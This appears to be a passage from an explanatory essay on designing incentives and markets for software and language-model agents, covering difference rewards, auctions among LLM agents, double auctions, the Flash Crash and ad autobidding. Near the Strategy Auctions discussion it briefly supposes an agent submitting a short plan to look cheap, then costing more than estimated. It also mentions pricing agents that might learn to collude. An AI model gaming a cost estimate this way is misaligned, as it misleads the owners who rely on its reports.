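Congestion can waste far more than 0.6%. Suppose ten jobs must each choose between two servers. A job on server A always takes 10 minutes. A job on server B takes as many minutes as there are jobs on B, so three jobs would take 3 minutes each. If *k* jobs use B, the total delay is 10(10 − *k*) + *k*² minutes.

| Jobs on B | Delay of each job on B | Delay added by the last job to join B | Total delay of all ten jobs |
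|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 91 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 76 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 75 |
| 6 | 6 | 11 | 76 |
| 9 | 9 | 17 | 91 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 100 |

If each job minimises its own delay, it chooses B whenever B would take less than 10 minutes. Nine jobs end up there, and the tenth could go to either server, since both would take 10 minutes. The total delay is 91 minutes if the tenth job chooses A and 100 if it chooses B, the same as if B didn't exist. Putting five jobs on each server would reduce the total to 75 minutes.

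An owner can fix this by giving each job a different objective. Let *G* be the performance of the whole system, which here is minus the total delay. The difference reward of agent *i* is

*Dᵢ* = *G*(with agent *i*) − *G*(without agent *i*).

Agent *i* cannot change the second term, so any action that raises *Dᵢ* raises *G* by the same amount. If the owner instead rewarded every agent with *G* itself, each job's reward would depend heavily on what the other nine did, and a learning agent would struggle to work out its own effect. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who developed this kind of reward around 2000, called one version the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

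A job that uses A adds 10 minutes to the total delay. A job that becomes the *k*-th user of B adds *k*² − (*k* − 1)², or 2*k* − 1, minutes. Under difference rewards, a job joins B only if 2*k* − 1 is below 10. The fifth job joins B because it adds 9 minutes, but the sixth would add 11, so it uses A. The total delay is 75 minutes.

This works like a congestion toll. The *k*-th job on B waits *k* minutes and makes each of the other *k* − 1 jobs wait one minute longer, an externality of *k* − 1 minutes. If the owner charges the job that externality as a toll, its total is *k* + (*k* − 1) = 2*k* − 1, the same number as before. Wellman's carriers correct the shippers' behaviour on the same principle, and the second-price auction also uses it, since the winner pays what the runner-up would have got from the item. An owner of software can add the externality to the objective, whereas a city that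 wants to charge drivers this way has to collect real money and estimate what their time is worth to them.

Difference rewards can be hard to calculate because they depend on what would have happened without the agent. This is easy to work out when there is a formula for delay, but for a team of language models writing a report, it may mean writing the report again with one member missing.

The jobs also have to choose in turn or adjust gradually, as Wellman's bidders did. If all ten check B while it is empty, each calculates that it would add only one minute, and all ten join.

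Agents can also get stuck when an improvement requires several of them to change at once. Suppose two programs would both run faster with a new file format but can't exchange data unless they use the same one. Neither can improve the system by switching alone, so both keep the old format under difference rewards.

### Paying for the earlier steps of a task

Some tasks pass through several agents in sequence, and only the last step produces a visible result. The owner then has to decide how much credit the earlier agents deserve. In 1985, the computer scientist John Holland analysed a method called the bucket brigade, in which each agent buys the unfinished task from the one before it, works on it and sells it to the next. Here is one successful run with a reward of 100 credits.

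| Agent | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 10 to the owner | 30 from the solver | 20 |
| Solver | 30 to the searcher | 60 from the checker | 30 |
| Checker | 60 to the solver | 100 as the reward | 40 |

If the searcher finds useless material, a solver that can recognise this will bid less and the searcher will lose money, so nobody has to judge the searcher's contribution.

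The weakness is that rewards reach the early agents slowly. At first, a reward enriches only the last agent in the chain. That agent can then bid more on the next run, which enriches the one before it, and so on. In a chain of ten steps, the first agent benefits only after about ten successful runs. If successes are rare, it may run out of money before then.

Eric Baum built on Holland's idea in the 1990s with the Hayek machine. He required that agents not create money when they pay each other, and that only one agent at a time own the problem. Both rules make it harder for an agent to grow rich without contributing. New agents replaced those that went broke. In 2000, Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported that such an economy had learned to solve almost all of a set of block-stacking puzzles with stacks 200 blocks high, but got only about halfway through solving a scrambled Rubik's cube.

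In 2020, Chang and colleagues replaced Holland's rule, under which the winner pays its own bid, with a second-price auction. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) report in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that, with this change, the best policy for the whole task is an equilibrium if each agent considers only its current transaction.

The difficulty is passing the payment back to the seller. Suppose the best buyer values an unfinished task at 60 credits and the runner-up values it at 45. The buyer pays 45. If the seller also receives 45, it gets less than its work is worth to the buyer, and if it receives 60, someone has to add 15. Chang and colleagues solved this by assuming that every agent has an exact copy, so the two highest bids are always equal.

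Gemp and colleagues object that the winner then earns nothing, so its owner has no reason to take part, and that no owner would create a competitor to its own agent. A single owner of all the agents doesn't have these problems, because it can copy any agent and order the agents to bid, although it has to pay for the extra computing.

Gemp and colleagues also tested what happens without competition. In a simulation, translation agents worked on the links between languages, and a finished translation earned $1. Translating directly from French to English cost $0.50, while going through Spanish cost $0.02. When each link had only one agent and the winner paid its own bid, an agent learned to bid almost nothing. Agents earlier in the chain could no longer cover their costs and dropped out, and the market eventually failed. A second-price auction kept sellers paid only through large subsidies,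 such as $0.88 for a text that had reached Spanish. With two agents on each link, the market recovered under two of the four bidding methods tested, and with four agents it recovered under all of them.

Someone who owns the whole chain has a simpler remedy. They can program every agent to bid the full value it expects. A buyer then pays the seller properly even without rivals, and no agent needs to make a profit. The market then does little more than pass estimates of value from each step to the one before, which ordinary reinforcement learning also does. The method also depends on whether agents can estimate what their work is worth.

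### Language-model agents that bid for work

Designers have recently built internal markets for several kinds of resource. In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents bid from private budgets for a place in a queue and for up to five minutes of uninterrupted running time. *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025) auctions the right to send messages to other agents, and an agent sends nothing if it predicts that its message would add too little. *Agora* (2026) auctions parts of a task. It scores each agent by its estimated chance of success, adjusted for past accuracy, minus an amount based on its cost and speed. The bidding also uses computing, because *Agora* queries every eligible agent about every part. With 20 parts and 10 eligible agents, it sends 200 queries before any work begins.

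It is harder to establish whether bidding beats a central scheduler, because a fair comparison needs the same models under both. Gemp and colleagues made three such comparisons. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) made another in *MarketBench*, with six models that bid to fix software bugs.

| Study and task | Market | Central control |
|---|---|---|
| Gemp and colleagues, questions on news and other documents | 73.4% | 48.4% |
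| Gemp and colleagues, questions that combine two paragraphs | 85.0% | 84.8% |
| Gemp and colleagues, competition mathematics | 74.8% | 72.6% |
| Fradkin and Krishnan, 50 software bugs | 46% | 54% |

In the document task, eight agents searched four separate collections, and a ninth wrote the answer. Under central control, one copy of the same small Gemini model chose every search. The market cost about 0.10 cents per question, compared with 0.03 cents for the single copy. A much larger model under central control scored 78.8% but cost 1.06 cents per question.

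The market may not account for all of the 25-point gain. The bidders had learned from many practice questions, whereas the central model worked from a prompt. The market also relied on a central model to rate how relevant each agent was to the question, and these ratings accounted for almost half the cost. When the bidders learned to bid by a different method, the market scored only 40%, worse than central control.

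In the paragraph task, the market matched the central model, even though the central model could see the titles of all ten paragraphs and each searching agent saw only its own paragraph. In the mathematics task, the agents bid on whether to improve an answer or submit it, so the auction determined when more computing was worth using.

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what the auction itself contributes. They rebuilt the Hayek machine using language models, fixed bids and a regular rent. Rich agents produced modified copies, and revised versions replaced bankrupt ones. In its best run, a team of limited Llama agents scored 57.0% on mathematics problems, against 51.9% for one unrestricted agent, but the team's average across runs was 43.9%.

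The full system averaged 52.5% on financial questions. It averaged 48.0% without auctions and 26.0% without revised agents to replace bankrupt ones, so most of the improvement came from selecting and rewriting agents. An owner can also do without a central planner or prices. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), agents claim tasks from a shared queue and post their findings for the others to use.

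Fradkin and Krishnan's market fixed 23 of 50 bugs, four fewer than were fixed when a single model read the tasks and assigned them. That difference is too small to show which method is better, since the same market had fixed 29 in an earlier run. But their other tests show why bidding can go wrong. If an agent earns money only when it succeeds, it has to ask for at least its cost divided by its chance of success to break even. Suppose two agents each cost $0.30 per attempt. One succeeds 80% of the time, knows it, and asks for $0.375. The other succeeds half the time but believes it succeeds 90% of the time, so it asks for $0.33 and wins with the lower bid.

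All six models, which date from 2025, made errors of this kind. Gemini 3 Pro Preview estimated its chance of success at 92.9% on average but succeeded on 80.6% of tasks. It estimated that it would use about 1,800 tokens per task but used about 56,000. GPT-5.2 had the same success rate but estimated its chances at only 63.2%. In the market, Gemini's confident bids beat those of models that would have done better. When Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a summary of its past results before it bid, the market fixed 28 bugs, one more than the central router did.

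*Why Coase needs Hayek*, a Strange Loop Canon blog post about a similar experiment, reports that putting a leading model in charge of other models cost four times as much as letting them compete, and produced worse results.

Another way around poor self-assessment is to judge the agents' plans. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026), four Qwen models of different sizes each submitted a short plan for a task. A central rule weighed each plan's predicted value against its cost, and cheaper models could revise their plans before the final choice. This cut use of the largest model by 52% and total cost by 35%, with slightly higher accuracy than the largest model alone. Conventional routers, which choose a model based on the task description, either did worse than the largest model or failed to save money.

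This system estimates cost from the length of an agent's plan and the model's price per token. That is reasonable when all the agents belong to one owner and none has been told to win as many jobs as possible. An agent from another firm could submit a short plan to look cheap, win the job and then cost more than estimated.

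## Auctions and exchanges between agents of different owners

A firm cannot order another firm's agent to bid its true cost, so when the agents in a market have different owners, a good outcome depends on both the agents' objectives and the rules of trade. Economists have tried to separate the effects of the two by studying markets whose traders have almost no intelligence.

### Random bids in a double auction

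Stock exchanges use versions of the continuous double auction, in which buyers can bid and sellers can make offers at any time. When a bid meets an offer, the two sides trade at whichever price came first. In 1962, the economist Vernon Smith showed that even small groups of inexperienced people who trade this way soon reach the price at which supply equals demand. They also obtain nearly all the possible gains from trade.

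To find out how much of this depended on the people, Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced them with programs that bid at random. Each market had twelve traders. Each trader knew its own values or costs for the units but nothing about the other traders. One version of the program drew any price from 1 to 200, even if trading at that price would lose money. The other drew only prices in that range that could not cause a loss, so a buyer that valued a unit at 110 bid between 1 and 110. Business students traded in the same markets for comparison.

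Ladley (2012) reports in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* that the students and the constrained programs both achieved close to 99% of the possible gains. The unconstrained programs achieved roughly 90% or less.

A small example shows why random bids can do so well. Suppose three buyers value a unit at 150, 110 and 70, and three sellers have costs of 40, 80 and 120. The largest possible total gain is 140, reached when the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers, in either pairing. If the third buyer gets the cheapest unit and the first buyer takes the next one, the total is only 100. But the third buyer can't bid above 70, so the other two often outbid it. The ban on trading at a loss also rules out a sale from the third seller to the third buyer, which would lose 50.

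Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, regardless of the traders' motives or intelligence. In *Importance of Being Intelligent*, Sunder (2022) still attributed these gains to market rules and structure.

Critics have attacked both the prices and the interpretation. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, by Gjerstad and Shachat, reported that the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 with constrained random programs and 1.70 with people, so the programs' prices never really settled. The computer scientist Dave Cliff showed in 1997 that Gode and Sunder's average prices were right because of the particular supply and demand curves they had used. According to *Studies on interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a review co-written by Cliff, other quite ordinary curves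 lead random traders to the wrong price and lower the gains. A replication, *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, found that the original result also depends on a detail of the trading protocol that earlier readers had missed.

Gjerstad and Shachat's other criticism concerns the ban on losses, which Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint and treated as part of the market. An exchange can stop a buyer from bidding money she does not have, but it cannot stop her from paying more than the good is worth to her, because it has no information about that value. The ban therefore belongs to the trader, as a very simple objective of never trading at a loss. Gode and Sunder's two kinds of program faced the same rules, and only those with this objective came close to 99%.

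So the market rules produced most of the gains from trade, but only when traders had at least that minimal objective, which a deployer can supply in one line of code. More skill seems to affect how the gains are divided more than how large they are. In a 1994 follow-up, Gode and Sunder ran markets with people, then with programs those people had designed, then with random programs. The total gains did not differ significantly, but the distribution of profits did.

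### People and programs in one market

If skill mainly changes who profits, the effect should appear in markets where people and programs trade together. *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001) reports the first controlled experiments on such markets, run at IBM. In each of six experiments, people traded against a similar number of programs.

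Two experiments used a program called ZIP, which adds a profit margin to its limit price. A seller with a minimum of $2.00 and a margin of 10% asks for $2.20, then adjusts the margin in response to other trades. The other four experiments used a program that estimates each price's chance of success from recent trading. Suppose it is buying with a limit of $10 and evaluates a bid of $7. It counts the accepted bids and the offers at or below $7, say eight in all, and the rejected bids at or above $7, say two. The estimated chance of success is 8/10, so the expected gain is 0.8 × $3, or $2.40. If a bid of $6 has a 50% chance, its expected gain is only $2, so the program bids $7.

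The programs consistently made significantly larger gains than the people. This surprised the IBM researchers, because people and programs had each come close to perfect efficiency when they traded only among themselves.

In *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction, Redux*, De Luca and Cliff repeated the experiment a decade later with six people and six programs per session. Each person received £20, and the best two earned a bonus. The experimenters tested ZIP and GDX, a newer program that also calculates whether to save a unit for a later trade. The table gives each group's profit as a percentage of what it would have earned if every trade had taken place at the equilibrium price.

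| Program | Programs' profit | People's profit | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP | 101.0% | 96.5% | 98.7% |
| ZIP | 103.7% | 93.1% | 98.4% |
| GDX | 105.5% | 78.9% | 92.3% |
| GDX | 107.4% | 80.9% | 94.3% |

GDX earned more than ZIP, but the market as a whole did worse. An agent that is better at pursuing its own profit can therefore lower welfare even when the rules stay the same. This result comes from four sessions with novice traders, so we can't tell from it how large the effect is elsewhere. The programs' advantage over people also depends on how they handle orders. In *Why Robots Failed*, people sometimes beat programs that managed one order at a time, but never beat programs that managed several.

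### First-price auctions and bid shading

The buyer who chose between $6 and $7 was accepting a lower chance of trading in return for a better price. Bidders make the same choice in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. They shade their bids, meaning they bid less than the item is worth to them, so that they gain if they win.

Suppose two agents, A and B, bid for the right to do a job. A values the job at 10 and bids 6. B values it at 8 and bids 7.2, so B wins, and welfare is 8 instead of 10.

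Both bids can be sensible. If a bidder thinks its rival's bid is equally likely to lie anywhere in some range, its best bid is halfway between the bottom of that range and its own value (provided this falls within the range). A may expect a weak rival that bids between 2 and 8, so it bids (2 + 10)/2 = 6. B may expect a strong rival that bids between 6.4 and 9.6, so it bids (6.4 + 8)/2 = 7.2. The loss occurs because A shades its bid by a larger proportion than B does. If both had shaded by the same proportion, A would still have won.

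The second-price rule avoids this problem, but the winner must trust the platform to report the runner-up's bid truthfully. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, therefore ask how much welfare would be lost under the simpler first-price rule if language models competed to answer users' queries. The winner pays its bid to the platform, answers the query and collects a reward that depends on the answer's quality. A model's value for a query is its expected reward minus its computing cost. If a correct answer earns 1, a model with an 80% chance of being right and a cost of 0.03 has a value of 0.77.

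Trivedi and colleagues express the price of anarchy as welfare in the worst equilibrium divided by the best achievable welfare. Theory guarantees the following shares.

| What holds for the bidders' values | Guaranteed share of the best welfare |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 1 − 1/*e*, or 63.2% |
| Each value is independent of the others | 1 − 1/*e*², or 86.5% |
| At least two bidders always have values of half the average top value or more | 81.6% |
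| All values come from the same distribution | 100% |

The 81.6% comes from what Trivedi and colleagues call a competitive floor. If the winning bid fell below half the average top value, a rival that valued the query at that level could profit by bidding slightly more. The floor secures half of the best achievable welfare, and the general guarantee secures 63.2% of the other half, so the total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.632 = 0.816.

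Models do not always face real competition. If two models reach 90% of the average top value on nine queries out of ten, the guarantee falls back to about 63%. With four such models it is about 74%, and with sixteen about 84%. A platform can also create competition by entering its own model and bidding that model's true value, which works like a reserve price.

To see what happens short of the worst case, Trivedi and colleagues used EmbedLLM, a dataset with scored answers from 112 language models to more than 30,000 questions in mathematics, coding and other fields. They kept 110 models and used each model's results on 16 similar questions to estimate its chance of answering a question correctly. Instead of having the models bid, they used a program that divided the questions into 20 groups and searched for an approximate equilibrium in each, once for a typical case and once for a case chosen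 to make welfare low.

| Way of assigning questions | Share of best welfare, all questions | Share in the method's worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| Auction, unfavourable equilibrium | 98.8% | 93.0% |
| Best model for each group | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| Best single model for everything | 78.1% | 6.0% |

The auction outperformed the other methods partly because its bidders had more information. Each bidder had an estimate of its chance of success on the specific question, whereas the rule that picked a model for each group used only the group. These estimates were also much better than those in Fradkin and Krishnan's market, where models badly misjudged their own chances. The 99.2% therefore reflects only the loss from shading bids. It also rests on the assumption that bidders maximise value minus payment, whereas bidders in advertising commonly have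 spending targets.

Competition among the strongest models mattered most. In a market with one strong model and three weak ones, the winner shaded its bid by 29.1% on average, and the unfavourable equilibrium lost 5.1% of welfare. When a second strong model replaced one of the weak ones, the loss fell to 0.8%.

### Matching without prices

Economists have designed matching mechanisms, which work from ranked lists of preferences, for some allocations that the highest bid doesn't decide. Schools, for example, do not usually auction places, and a job candidate cares about who hires her as well as what they pay.

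In deferred acceptance, each applicant first applies to their favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until no one is rejected. Because no acceptance is final before the end, applicants lose nothing by trying their favourite first, so they can never do better by misreporting their preferences. The result is stable, meaning no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned partners.

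Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, compared matching mechanisms with free negotiation between language-model agents. They gave the agents the same kind of problem framed as a job market, high-school admissions or the allocation of nursery places. The mechanisms generally produced more stable and more efficient matches than negotiation, as theory predicts. The agents also reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people did in comparable experiments.

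The theory did less well at predicting which mechanism would produce the most honest reports. In top trading cycles, participants exchange places in rings, and honesty is always a best choice. A modified form of deferred acceptance gives applicants better places overall, but an applicant can sometimes gain by submitting a false list. But top trading cycles did not always produce more truthful reports than the modified mechanism, so the agents can't have been honest only because they worked out that honesty would benefit them. A formal guarantee that lying can't help is still useful when agents have different owners, because a rival could instruct its agent to look for lies that would.

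### What speed does to an exchange

Rules can also determine what kind of skill an agent needs. Most stock exchanges keep a continuous order book, a list of unfilled bids and offers. They process orders one at a time, taking the best price first and, among equal prices, the earliest order.

Suppose a dealer offers 1,000 shares at $10.00, and public news then raises their value to $10.10. The dealer sends a cancellation while faster traders send orders to buy. If one of those orders arrives a thousandth of a second before the cancellation, the dealer loses $100, even though everyone read the same news. Dealers cover these losses by charging ordinary investors more to trade. Faster computers don't end the race, because each trader still gains by being faster than the others.

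In 2015, the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a second, and then fills them all at a single price. The dealer usually has time to cancel before the interval ends. If the news arrives too late for that, the fast traders compete in the same batch and their bids push the price towards $10.10, so the dealer gets most of the $100. An agent trained to make a profit would learn to be fast in the first market and to offer good prices in the second, even though its programmed objective is the same in both.

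Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić build a general argument on this comparison in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (2026). They argue that improving the agents may not be enough if the rules reward races, strategic delay or manipulation. They want exchanges to define their matching rules in a formal language, so that researchers can prove which behaviour the rules allow, not just simulate it. Their paper contains no measurements, and they acknowledge that batches interrupt the continuous discovery of prices. Gode and Sunder had found the same trade-off with random traders in 1997. Collecting all bids before trading raised efficiency, but prices took longer to emerge.

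*The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested trading in batches in a simulated prediction market, where contracts paid out according to whether a dataset was released. Some participants had agents to trade for them, and others traded slowly. The slow traders lost an average of 3.4 per episode under continuous trading but gained an average of 9.2 with batches. Prices also came closer to what all the available evidence justified when trades were batched. When only agents traded, the two rules gave the same results.

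In a version where Claude models read the news and reported probabilities, batches still improved the market as a whole in all six runs, but they no longer helped the slow traders. Real investors have moved towards batches anyway. Chen and colleagues cite a central-bank review of trading in large companies' shares in Amsterdam. The review excluded firms that trade for their own account and found that the proportion of trading done through the continuous order book fell from 65% to under 45% between 2020 and 2025, as investors moved to the auction at the end of the day.

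### The Flash Crash and trading halts

Speed is more dangerous when many programs react to each other. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss, in what is now called the Flash Crash. In a joint report that September, the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, described how a fund company had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

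High-speed traders bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The volume looked like demand even though few buyers wanted to keep what they bought, and all of this could happen without any program malfunctioning.

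An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. A halt breaks the loop in which one sale sets off the next, and it gives buyers time to place orders. But a halt in one market leaves the others open, and many individual shares continued to fall after the futures had recovered. A few traded for a cent. US regulators later added price limits for individual shares, with a five-minute pause if trading cannot continue within them.

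Halting trading doesn't remove the cause of the selling, which can start again if the programs have the same instructions when trading resumes. Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it begins. Agents that run on the same language model could react alike even without watching each other. Chen and colleagues cite a related theoretical result by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), which shows that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone.

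### Whether prices still carry information

Some followers of Hayek have a deeper objection to markets of agents. The Mises Wire opinion piece *When AI Agents Trade with AI Agents, Price Discovery Dies* argues that when two agents agree on a price, the price was already implicit in the objectives their deployers gave them. People, by contrast, often find out what something is worth to them only when they have to decide whether to buy it. The piece also argues that no objective can encode entrepreneurs' ability to notice opportunities that nobody has yet described. It compares agent markets to central planning and recommends that people approve important trades.

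The argument about prices doesn't account for what each deployer knows. Two objectives taken together may imply a price, but neither deployer has seen the other's objective. Hayek thought the purpose of prices was to bring together such scattered knowledge, and Gode and Sunder's random traders achieved most of the possible gains without knowing anyone else's values. Prices can also change while objectives stay fixed. The review that Cliff co-wrote reports that ZIP programs adapt rapidly when supply or demand shifts.

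There is also some evidence from real share prices. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2026), who also co-authored *The Market Is the Reward*, found that GPT-4 could predict share returns from company news, but that prediction became harder as more investors adopted language models. This suggests that prices were reflecting the news sooner.

If prices absorb public news at once, traders earn less by analysing it and have less reason to look for more. A contest at the Santa Fe Institute in the early 1990s shows what can result. The winning program, Kaplan's Sniper, waited while others bid and offered, then took a good deal once their prices had come close together. It did well because the others found the price for it. In a market made up only of Snipers, everyone waits until just before closing, and the final rush of trades does not reach the equilibrium price.

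Mises Wire's main evidence is digital advertising, where it says fraud consumes 20% to 30% of spending. Fraudsters imitate the signals of human attention that buyers' programs look for. This shows the danger of a proxy objective that is easy to fake, but it doesn't show that agents with better measures would produce uninformative prices. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, predicts that agents will make searching and contracting cheaper but will also cause congestion and make pricing more obscure, which is another way prices could become less informative.

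The point about entrepreneurs is harder to answer, because in all these trading experiments the researchers fixed the goods and their values in advance. No trader could have invented a product or discovered a new taste. A language-model agent told broadly to make money might look for new opportunities, but the experiments did not test this. Knowledge Problem, a blog written from Hayek's view of markets, predicts that the main difficulty will move from carrying out trades to learning and stating what people want. An agent can use its deployer's knowledge in the market only if the deployer has conveyed it.

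### Designing the market as well as the trader

Researchers usually train an agent in a fixed market and credit the agent with whatever it earns. Because the market's rules influence the results, Chen and colleagues propose designing four parts of the market together with its participants: who stands ready to buy and sell, how the market rewards new information, who decides what a contract pays, and how the market matches orders. The designer would choose these to maximise a stated goal, such as accurate prices net of costs, provided no person ends up worse off than under some reference arrangement. Rules can also affect whether pricing agents learn to collude.

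One simulation compared tuning the four parts together with tuning each for its own goal, on the same budget. Joint tuning raised the market's average score from 2.62 to 4.69 and did better in 37 of 40 simulated worlds. This improvement came from the trading rule, whose best setting depended on whether slow traders were present. The gain had been expected to come from tuning evidence and human review together, because evidence would reduce the need for people to review outcomes.

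When the market paid a news-monitoring agent for each report, the agent filed the same evidence repeatedly, and the average number of wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per world. With Claude models reading the news, the payment rule also changed how much a better agent was worth. When the monitor was paid only for new evidence, people represented by the stronger model made 12.5 more per episode than those represented by the weaker one. When it was paid for each report, the difference was 2.9, too small to distinguish from zero.

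Chen and colleagues registered the simulation's design in advance, but no real people took part. They did not compare the market with averaging the agents' forecasts, which they accept may work better when information is easy to get and contributors cooperate. A badly chosen goal for the whole market can fail like any other proxy objective. An operator that both trades contracts and decides what they pay could profit from false decisions, so Chen and colleagues would keep the two roles separate even if combining them were cheaper.

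## Automated bidding in advertising auctions

Most of the agent markets described so far ran in laboratories or simulations, but in online advertising, software already bids against software for real money to meet numerical objectives that advertisers set. Worldwide advertising spending passed $1 trillion for the first time in 2024, according to figures quoted in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026). *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis, 2026) cites industry data showing that over 70% of advertisers on platforms such as Google depend on automated bidding.

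When someone searches or opens a page, the platform auctions the right to show that person an ad. An advertiser can't set every bid by hand, so it gives a bidding agent a goal and some limits.

### What the advertiser enters and what the agent computes

In the oldest version, the advertiser enters a daily budget and a list of keywords, and the agent gets as many clicks as it can within that budget. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers, describes two newer versions. In one, the advertiser enters the most it will pay per sale on average, such as $20. In the other, it enters a target return, the least value it will accept on average for each dollar spent. The delivery company DoorDash lets brands set a target return. Its agent now optimises for sales instead of clicks, according to DoorDash's *Auto-bidding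 Continues to Evolve with New Enhancements* (2026).

For each slot, a machine-learning model predicts what the advertiser would gain. If 5% of people like the viewer click on the ad, 10% of those who click buy something, and a purchase is worth $40, the slot is worth $0.20.

Let *vⱼ* be the value of slot *j* and *pⱼ* its price, let *xⱼ* be 1 if the agent wins the slot and 0 if not, and let *τ* be the target return. The agent's problem is then to

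maximise Σ *xⱼvⱼ*, subject to Σ *xⱼpⱼ* ≤ (1/*τ*) Σ *xⱼvⱼ*.

A budget *B* adds the condition Σ *xⱼpⱼ* ≤ *B*. With a target return of 4, the agent may spend up to a quarter of the value it wins. An agent that maximises the value it wins within such limits is called a value maximiser. Auction theory usually assumes that an agent maximises profit instead, Σ *xⱼ*(*vⱼ* − *pⱼ*). Payments matter to a value maximiser only because they count towards its limits, so it benefits from saving money only if it can then buy something else.

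An agent that maximises value subject to a target return should bid differently from one that maximises profit, even in a second-price auction. In an example from *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (2024), an agent with a target return of 1 wins two items by bidding its values. The items are worth 8 in total and cost 7. A third item is worth 7 and costs 8. A profit maximiser would not buy it, but a value maximiser can use the surplus of 1 from the first two items to cover the loss. It bids 7/6 of each item's value and wins all three, getting 15 in value for 15 in spending.

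The agent needs only one number for this, the multiplier it applies to every value. To get the most value under its limit, it should first buy the slots that cost least per dollar of value and continue until it reaches the limit. A bid of *m* times the value wins exactly those slots that cost less than *m* per dollar of value. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019) proved in *Autobidding with Constraints* that a bidding formula of this kind is optimal, apart from a few slots at the margin, if and only if the auction is truthful. In a first-price auction, the bid also sets the price, so the agent can gain by using different multipliers for different slots.

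Future prices are unknown, so the agent adjusts the multiplier between auctions. The survey describes a simple rule for a profit maximiser with a budget *B* for *m* auctions. The agent bids *v*/(1 + *α*). After each auction, it adds *η*(*p* − *B*/*m*) to *α*, where *p* is the amount it just paid and *η* is a small step size, and it never lets *α* fall below zero.

Suppose the budget is $10 for 100 auctions, or $0.10 per auction, and *α* is 1. The agent bids $0.50 for a slot worth $1. If it wins and pays $0.30, it has spent $0.20 more than the per-auction budget. With *η* = 0.1, *α* rises to 1.02, and the agent's next bid for a $1 slot falls to about $0.495. If it loses, *α* falls to 0.99 and the next bid rises to about $0.503. When values and prices follow a stable pattern, the agent's total loss compared with perfect foresight grows only with the square root of the number of auctions, so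 the average loss per auction shrinks towards zero. Researchers have proved a similar result for value maximisers that have both a budget and a target return.

But prices may not follow a stable pattern, because rival agents are adjusting too. The survey summarises work by Paes Leme and colleagues, who found that two such agents can settle at either of two outcomes, depending on where they start, and that three can cycle without settling.

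### How a spending rule can waste almost half the value

Suppose advertisers A and B each use a value maximiser with a target return of 1, and two slots are for sale in separate second-price auctions. A values slot 1 at $10 and slot 2 at $1. B values only slot 2, at $10. Nobody else wants slot 1, so A gets it free. A's agent can then spend up to $10 plus the value of whatever else it wins.

| A's bid on slot 2 | Winner and price | A's value | A's spending | A's profit | Welfare |
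|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | B pays $1 | $10 | $0 | $10 | $20 |
| $11 | A pays $10 | $11 | $10 | $1 | $11 |

A's agent chooses the second row because $11 of value is more than $10, and $10 of spending is within its limit. B can't outbid A without breaking its own rule, because it would have to pay $11 for a slot worth $10 to B. B's ad would have been worth ten times as much as A's in that slot, but A can afford to keep B out because slot 1 cost A nothing.

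A profit maximiser would never do this. It would judge slot 2 on its own and refuse to pay $10 for something worth $1.

The waste grows as the value of slot 2 to A shrinks. If A valued it at 10 cents, welfare would be $10.10 instead of $20. As that value approaches zero, the best achievable welfare approaches twice the actual welfare. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta used a similar pair of slots to show that the price of anarchy is at least 2, and proved that it is no higher than 2 for any number of advertisers and slots.

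With target returns of 1, the proof has three steps:

1. Every agent bids at least its value, because a slot that costs less than it is worth only makes the limit easier to meet.
2. Compare the equilibrium with the best allocation. Some slots go to the same advertiser in both, and their combined value can't exceed the equilibrium welfare. For each of the others, the winner pays at least the bid of the advertiser who should have had the slot, and so at least that advertiser's value.
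3. Total payments can't exceed the total value that the agents win. The misplaced slots would therefore have added at most one more helping of equilibrium welfare, and the best welfare is at most twice the actual welfare.

When advertisers have budgets, researchers use a measure called liquid welfare. Each advertiser counts for the value it wins divided by its target return, or for its budget if that is lower. An advertiser with a target of 1 and a $50 budget that wins slots worth $80 counts for $50. The survey cites proofs that the guarantee of one half can also hold while multipliers are still changing, for agents that follow update rules like the one above, even if they never reach an equilibrium.

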